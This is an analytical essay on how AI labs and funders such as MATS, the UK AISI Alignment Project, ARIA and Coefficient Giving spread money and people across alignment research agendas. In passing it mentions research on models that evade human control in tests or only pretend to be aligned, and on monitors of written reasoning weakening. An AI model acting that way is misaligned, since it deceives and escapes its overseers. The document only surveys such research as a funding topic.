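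"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" identified three areas in which the labs had published little or nothing and seemed unlikely to gain much more reason to do so: models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, safety when many AI systems interact, and AI designed to be safe from the outset. Its count of papers is now more than two years old, omits unpublished work, and gives small and large papers equal weight. The prediction about deliberately misaligned models has also held up poorly. By the end of 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team was citing better techniques for building them as one reason for its change of direction.

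The labs' plans differ in emphasis, but all include using AI to help supervise AI, monitoring models for bad behaviour and testing safeguards on existing models. The labs also mostly expect dangerous AI to develop from present systems. DeepMind states this assumption explicitly, and Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, relies on a similar one when he says safeguards can evolve along with the models.

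Suppose each of three labs has a 40% chance of finding an alignment method that works. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.6³ = 78%.

Now suppose that all three depend on dangerous AI resembling today's models, that there is a 50% chance it will, and that each lab then has an 80% chance of success. Each lab still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to

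0.5 × (1 − 0.2³) = 50%.

A fourth lab with the same assumption would add almost nothing. Even a hundred such labs could not raise the total above 50%, but one small group that made the opposite assumption could.

Written reasoning is becoming less useful as a warning sign, which is an example of such a shared weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors and train their models separately, yet both found this safeguard weakening in their latest models. DeepMind's second line of defence also relies heavily on monitoring, although monitors can use evidence besides written reasoning.

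Each lab builds its own powerful AI, and one misaligned system might be enough for a catastrophe. If the labs kept their methods secret, all three would have to succeed separately, and with independent 40% chances that happens only 6% of the time. The 78% figure assumes that whichever lab finds a working method shares it, and that the others adopt it before they build something dangerous.

The labs share some of their alignment work. OpenAI said in 2023 that helping to align other companies' models was an important part of its job. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for popular open models, and DeepMind's interpretability team used an Anthropic experiment as its main example of useful work.

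Sharing results can also make the labs more alike, as it did for Zollman's scientists. Around the time DeepMind's team changed course, a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team was still arguing, in a personal capacity, for the ambitious approach. One reader considered the two companies' complementary approaches a win for everyone, as long as both kept publishing. Now that Anthropic's team has also turned to nearer-term work, complete reverse-engineering depends more on whoever still pursues it at OpenAI or outside the big labs.

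## How funders and training programmes have tried to buy breadth

Agendas that the big labs drop or never take up need outside funding. Outside funders can also pay people to develop new agendas. The argument that a field without a paradigm should pursue many agendas assumes, as its fourth premise, that more money yields more distinct agendas. Adam Shimi tested this premise in 2022 with Refine, an incubator at the London AI safety company Conjecture.

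### Refine

Shimi attributed the shortage of new agendas partly to the usual training. Newcomers mostly learned from established researchers and picked up their assumptions along with their skills. Those who started alone got almost no feedback. Many potential researchers also wrongly believed that they first had to read the whole literature or master mathematics, philosophy or machine learning.

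Refine took five people from August to October 2022 and covered their living costs with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on different ways of seeing the alignment problem. For the other ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed the assumptions and flaws with Shimi, wrote the ideas up, and developed or dropped them. As a generalist mentor, his role was to look for the merits and faults of any approach without steering people towards one of his own.

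Refine aimed to produce researchers with their own "radically different agendas". Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports what the five participants were doing a few weeks after the programme ended. Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still building an agenda, another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training before working on alignment directly. Shimi, who ran the programme, scored it 0 out of 5.

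Refine did better by other measures. The participants all said they would highly recommend the programme, and between them they published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, where much of the field's discussion takes place. Several established researchers thought the participants had come to understand the alignment problem deeply, though others were less positive.

Shimi blamed the failure on three things. First, he had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that many alignment researchers already belong to. The applicants were therefore much alike, and he had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. Second, he had not selected hard enough for people who wanted to start conceptual work at once, could bear the strain of independent research, had their own ideas and could change their minds. Most participants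 did well on these traits, but each was weak on at least one. Third, he thought the teaching should have begun by surveying existing research and looking for flaws in it, though this would have made Refine more like the ordinary training whose influence he wanted to avoid.

Five participants are too few to show that the idea cannot work. If each had a 20% chance of producing a radically different agenda, all five would fail 33% of the time. At 10%, all five would fail 59% of the time, yet a funder might be happy with that rate, since fifty participants would produce five new agendas on average. The result does make a high success rate unlikely, because if each participant had a 45% chance, all five would fail only 5% of the time. A few weeks is also a short time to judge an agenda. Conjecture did not run a second cohort, so nobody found out whether better recruitment would have helped.

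Shimi stopped partly because he had come to doubt the aim. He now thought that the hardest part of alignment is working out what would solve it, and a programme that trains new researchers leaves that part to them. This could be the right choice if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own. But he had a line of research that he considered promising and completely neglected, and he thought he was worse at running programmes than almost anyone else who did it. He stopped trying to produce unusual agendas so that he could work on one himself, so his decision is not a rejection of pluralism.

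### Apprentices and outsiders

Shimi was also more willing to stop because other programmes were growing. The largest of these, MATS, trains people mostly within existing agendas by placing them with mentors. In 2023 its staff said that they did not try to maximise originality. They wanted researchers to combine broad knowledge of several disciplines with technical depth and careful thinking about how to find things out. One critic of Shimi's aim thought that, with so little time and money, the field should develop only five to seven conceptual approaches, or even fewer. MATS's leadership disagreed because alignment might need a radically new approach.

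MATS can now offer far more variety than it could in the winter of 2023–24, when it had 20 mentors and 63 participants. It now has about 100 mentors and takes about 120 fellows per cohort. The number of agendas has probably grown more slowly than the number of mentors, since several mentors may work on the same agenda.

MATS's selection process favours people whose experience already matches the work they apply for. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026. MATS used a language model to remove those who clearly fell short and to score the rest. The top 600 or so then applied to particular mentors, whose teams ranked them, and about 120 received offers. For experimental work, half of an applicant's score came from research skills, 35% from technical ability and 15% from soft skills. MATS counted the research part in full if the applicant's experience directly matched the work, but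 multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant.

An applicant from a distant field with perfect marks would therefore score

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.8.

Someone with directly relevant experience could get the same score with research skills of only 60%. This rule makes sense for a mentor who needs help with a project lasting a few months. But it disadvantages the applicants who are most likely to see the problem differently, and Refine had too few of those to begin with.

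The latest outcome data come from a survey of 123 MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025. Of the 20 respondents from one of the 2024–25 cohorts, 75% had published something since the programme, compared with 33% of the 18 from the most recent cohort, who had less time to publish. The employment figures are harder to trust. In the most recent cohort, 94% reportedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, while MATS's summary says the share at safety organisations ranged from 50% to at least 80% across cohorts. Successful alumni were also more likely to respond, so MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

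When alumni explained how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. All of these would help someone join an existing team. The survey analysis counts jobs, grants and papers but not new agendas, so it provides good evidence that MATS supplies the field with researchers, but hardly any about whether MATS makes the field more varied.

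PIBBSS, a fellowship that recruits from other disciplines, addresses Refine's recruitment problem more directly. Shimi thought it had brought together a more diverse group than his own, but that it too had trouble recruiting from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. He considered its fellows a good pool of candidates for a programme like Refine. However, PIBBSS does not necessarily aim at new agendas, and a physicist or biologist who joins the field may well work on an existing one.

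Other people in the field shared Shimi's worry about sameness. *Big Picture AI Safety* summarises interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Among their most common complaints were that the field was too insular, that its members did not think independently enough, and that it relied too much on highly theoretical arguments. A programme for conceptual researchers could make the last of these worse. The experts did disagree about one of the assumptions that matter most for choosing agendas. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to the language models of the time, and four expected it to be quite different.

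### Two open calls

A funder can also look for breadth by publishing a list of problems and inviting anyone to apply. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, did this in early 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants only had to write 300 words at first, and the foundation promised to reply within two weeks.

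Its list had 21 research areas. Eight were favourites, including attempts to make AI systems evade human control under test conditions, and experiments on models that only pretend to be aligned. Proposals in three areas had to meet a higher bar: language models designed to be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence.

The last of these was the category for entirely new agendas, which Open Philanthropy included because there was an "important and salient possibility" that no current approach would be enough for superintelligence. Pluralists want new agendas mainly for this reason, yet the foundation advised applicants who had a choice to avoid the category. It also admitted that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew.

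The higher bar is defensible, because an evaluator can compare a proposed experiment with earlier ones but has little to compare a new agenda with, and most new agendas will probably fail. But it limits how much breadth such a call can add to the field. The foundation encouraged variety within agendas, for instance by asking interpretability researchers for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied way to find the features in a network. Its call was less likely to attract an agenda that rested on assumptions nobody at the foundation shared.

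The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took a broader approach with the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with money from governments, charities and companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million) of the £27 million total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back it, so some of the companies that have narrowed their own alignment work are paying for a wider range of research elsewhere.

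UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed them for relevance, feasibility and innovation, how easily others could act on the results, and the ability of the team. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and had expert reviewers and a moderation board choose 60. The winning projects were in just eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

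The projects come from fields as different as economics, cognitive science and learning theory. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how incentives and information could keep AI systems under control, including the effects of designers choosing what an AI remembers and forgets. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict the kind of model it will produce. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

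These projects are good evidence that money can bring established academics from other fields into alignment, which Refine's advertising did not do. It is too early to tell whether these academics will produce agendas that outlast their grants. The grants average £450,000 each, which is enough for a small team to explore an idea but not to train large models.

Even the variety may not last, because an academic who moves into alignment for one grant may have to leave when it ends. UK AISI had promised a second round in the summer of 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. AISI does expect to offer other academic grants.

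Krakovna suggested that funders hold a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check, as did Wu and O'Connor in a similar form. None of the programmes described here does this. If AISI had drawn the Alignment Project's 60 winners at random from its shortlist of 101, on average about 36 of the same projects would have won, along with 24 that the reviewers turned down. This would have done harm if the reviewers could tell which projects were worse. Otherwise, it would have saved them work and might have let through some ideas that reviewers tend to dislike. AISI could find out whether its reviewers can tell by following a few of the rejected projects that got money elsewhere.

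### One large bet

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gave most of its money to a single vision. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the budget as £59 million. David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy while mathematical proofs limited the risk of harm. He hoped this would persuade countries to agree that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that could verify its safety.

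This broadened the field's portfolio because it did not rely on giving a model good aims or on interpreting its internal reasoning. ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed, but it first funded a small amount of parallel work by paying up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals.

In November 2025, shortly before the deadline for those proposals, ARIA cancelled the competition. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI progress would soon provide much of what the £18 million was supposed to buy, and he would probably not have chosen any of the teams. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop immediately,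 and the chief executive soon agreed to stop.

The money went to another part of the programme, an open-source toolkit that lets AI agents write mathematical models and proofs that people can check. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. She now aims mainly to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in 2027.

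ARIA stopped quickly, before spending the £18 million, as a funder with one large bet should when circumstances change. Its reason fits Jurkovic's advice to postpone engineering that AI will soon make much easier. A committee of several funders might have taken far longer. But the field also lost part of an unusual agenda for reasons that had little to do with whether it would work. Dalrymple and Ammann report no technical result against gatekeepers. ARIA still funds the mathematics behind them, so another group could return to the original idea, though it would have to find its own funder and persuade governments that the idea is realistic.

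### Letting other people choose

The funders described so far each relied on a small group of staff or reviewers, who may share the same blind spots. One way around this is regranting, in which a funder gives budgets to several people, called regrantors, who each decide independently what to support. A project then needs support from only one regrantor, so an idea that most experts dislike still has a chance of being funded.

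Manifund, an online platform, works this way and can pay out a grant within days. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's funders whose figures are often best guesses, estimates that Manifund made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made 226 grants listed under AI safety, worth about $400 million. The average grant was therefore about $26,000 at Manifund and $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving. Manifund can fund many small explorations, but someone whose idea works will soon need a larger funder.

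Regranting does not guarantee variety, because the grants depend on whom the regrantors know. The research non-profit FAR.AI has $12 million from Open Philanthropy to pass on to academics and independent researchers. It explains in *Grantmaking* that it has too few staff to consider anyone not nominated by experts with a strong track record, though it plans to open the process later. Its grants might reach people Open Philanthropy had missed, but probably not people unknown to all the established experts.

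### The money arrives

By 2026 a shortage of money was no longer the field's main problem. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The foundation committed $352 million in August alone. Other donors are giving more too. The funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave roughly $550 million for AI safety of all kinds in 2025 and may give about $1.8 billion in 2026, though these totals count some money twice. Coefficient Giving's share would fall from nearly three-quarters to a little over half.

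Some of the new money is linked to the AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million in 2026, and people in the field expect large donations after Anthropic sells shares to the public. More donors are good for variety, but less so if their fortunes and views of AI come from the same few labs.

The growth in funding led to a debate about how to spend it. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that as money becomes plentiful, the main danger shifts from funding the wrong things to overlooking the right ones. The critic also saw short timelines as a reason to spread money over uncorrelated bets, and blamed missed opportunities on grantmakers' need for legible proposals, whose value an outsider can see and compare in advance. Each decision to reject a vague proposal can be defended, but together these decisions may exclude whole kinds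 of work, such as projects whose goals become clear only along the way.

This is a plausible account of why "new moonshots" faced a higher bar. The critic's examples are less convincing. In one, an experiment, about 1,000 Americans helped to write principles for an AI model, and the model was as capable as one with expert-written principles and less biased. That may be a better way to decide what an AI should value, but it does not show how to make a very capable AI adhere to those values. Another example, strengthening democracy, might well reduce the dangers of AI without being an alignment agenda. And nobody knows how many good projects grantmakers have overlooked, because those projects did not happen.

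The critic proposed four remedies: more small grants through regrantors, fellowships that train grantmakers from unusual backgrounds, workshops of one to three months for people who think in very different ways, and setting the criteria for judging a project when it is funded instead of when the researcher applies. The workshops sound much like Refine, which suggests they would have to recruit much more widely than Refine did. The last remedy looks the most useful. A funder could accept a vague proposal, agree with the researcher on what would count as progress after six to twelve months, and stop funding the project if there was none. Shimi, for example, could score Refine honestly only because he had stated a clear aim beforehand.

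### What the grantmakers say

Coefficient Giving says the main limit on what it can do is its staff's time, not money. It has about 70 staff working on AI safety, or one for every $14 million it expects to give in 2026. It expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. Staff who each have to give away that much money cannot spend weeks on every small, strange proposal, which partly explains a preference for large grants to teams they already trust.

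The foundation has made its decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It once approved $10 million twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wants to set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. A grantmaker with this much freedom can back an idea that a committee would find too odd. It is also easier to approve a grant quickly for a Fields Medal winner than for someone unknown.

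Coefficient Giving also hedges on when transformative AI will arrive. One team plans for it within a few years, while the others prepare for a range of dates. The foundation has also launched Project Tailwind to find people who could start ambitious new organisations, and thinks many of them now work at the leading AI companies. Founders from those companies would have the experience that new teams need, but they might also bring the companies' assumptions with them, much as Shimi feared that apprentices would bring their mentors'.

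The foundation's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, which tries to combine breadth with size. It brings together researchers from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks develop during training. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was AISI's chief scientist. The founders believe that most safety research at the AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", nearly all of them experimental. They want theoretical reasons for confidence that an AI that behaves well in tests will also behave well elsewhere.

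Resolution does not think any single approach is highly likely to succeed, so it plans to pursue several, including ways to supervise very capable AI, mathematical theories of learning, and game theory. A handful of research directors reporting to Irving will each have considerable freedom to choose what their teams study and whom to hire.

So the people who had spread £27 million across 60 projects chose to do their own work within one organisation. They argue that the approaches can fill one another's gaps. For example, Timaeus's theory might show when during training a developer can best influence a model, but not what behaviour to aim for, which research on supervision might supply. If separate organisations exchanged ideas only every six months and superintelligence was a few years away, they would have time for very few exchanges. Nineteenth-century chemists benefited in the same way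 from borrowing parts of rival systems, but they had much more time to do it.

Putting several bets in one organisation means that a single failure of management could end them all, as it did for OpenAI's Superalignment team. This risk matters less when each bet is unlikely to succeed. Suppose there are five bets, each with a 10% chance of success in a healthy organisation, and any organisation has a 50% chance of collapsing. Five separate organisations would have a 23% chance of at least one success, and a single organisation 20%. If working together raised each bet's chance from 10% to just 12%, the single organisation would do slightly better, at 24%. But if each bet had a 40% chance, separate organisations would have a 67% chance of at least one success, against 46% for a single one. So long shots like Resolution's lose little protection by sharing an organisation. The example assumes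 that the directors keep pursuing different ideas, but people who share a building may start to think alike.

Another drawback, which Resolution's founders acknowledge, is that it will compete with other new organisations for experienced researchers, who are scarce. It does not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, so it may leave less room for younger researchers with agendas of their own. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* adds that $52 million of the grant depends on success in hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. The rest includes a small budget for regranting to outsiders.

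| Programme | Money | Spread over | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's call (2025) | About $40m | 21 listed areas, eight of them favoured | The foundation's staff |
| Alignment Project (first round) | £27m | 60 projects in many disciplines | AISI, expert reviewers and a moderation board |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | One vision, later revised | A programme director, with ARIA's leadership |
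| Manifund (2025) | About $6m | 234 grants | Individual regrantors |
| Resolution (2026) | Up to $160m | Several approaches in one organisation | Research directors under one leader |

Resolution's grant is more than four times as large as the whole first round of the Alignment Project. It makes the field broader if the money would otherwise have gone to more work on current models. If the money would instead have funded sixty more small projects, the field may have given up some variety for a better chance of developing a few ideas properly. Kitcher's S-shaped curve would justify that choice if theoretical agendas need a critical mass, but the founders' best evidence that they do is that small theory groups have not yet changed how companies train their largest models.

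### An attempt to agree on priorities

Funders could coordinate better if researchers agreed on what needed doing. In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore to seek such agreement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes how the organisers drew up a list of research priorities from earlier reports, sent it to everyone who attended, and revised it over several rounds until it represented points of broad agreement.

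The resulting list is very broad. Its 13 smaller areas fall under four main ones: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after their release, and making society more resilient. They range from specifying what an AI should do to responding when something goes wrong. The organisers made resilience a separate area in 2026 because misuse and accidents were growing despite efforts to prevent them, which is close to the reasoning behind ARIA's new plan. Only part of the list concerns alignment. Other priorities include defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, protection of children from sexual abuse images, and the mental health of chatbot users.

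The list sorts research by purpose rather than by agenda, which is probably why so many people could agree to it. Some entries are more specific, such as checking that AI systems that supervise other AI systems can be trusted, or using AI that does not act on its own as a safeguard for AI that does. But the Consensus does not say how much money each area should get or what a funder should drop.

It can therefore help a funder notice a gap, but it gives little help in choosing between two agendas that would fill that gap. Pluralists benefit modestly, because an early consensus on one agenda could have deprived its rivals of funding, and a list this inclusive is unlikely to do so. But a process that keeps whatever most participants accept has no obvious place for an idea that only one of them believes in.

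### Counting people and money

To judge how broad the field is, we would want to know how many people and how much money each agenda has. Most of the available funding figures are grouped by funder instead. Coefficient Giving reports one total for technical safety, security and the growth of the field, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* totals each donor's grants without separating theory from experiments, or alignment from policy. The labs, which probably spend the most on alignment, publish no comparable figures.

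Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for work on controlling AI that may be misaligned. Together with Resolution's grant, that makes up to $230 million for two organisations with quite different approaches, neither of which depends on one company's products. Theorists can now hope for sums that only experimental groups could have expected a few years ago, provided they belong to a group that Coefficient Giving already trusts.

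Arb Research's *Shallow review*, still the best current source on staffing, roughly estimates that more than 500 full-time staff were working on iterative alignment at the end of 2025. Resolution hopes to have between 40 and 80 staff two years after its launch. Even with 80, it would have less than a sixth as many people across all its approaches as iterative alignment already had.
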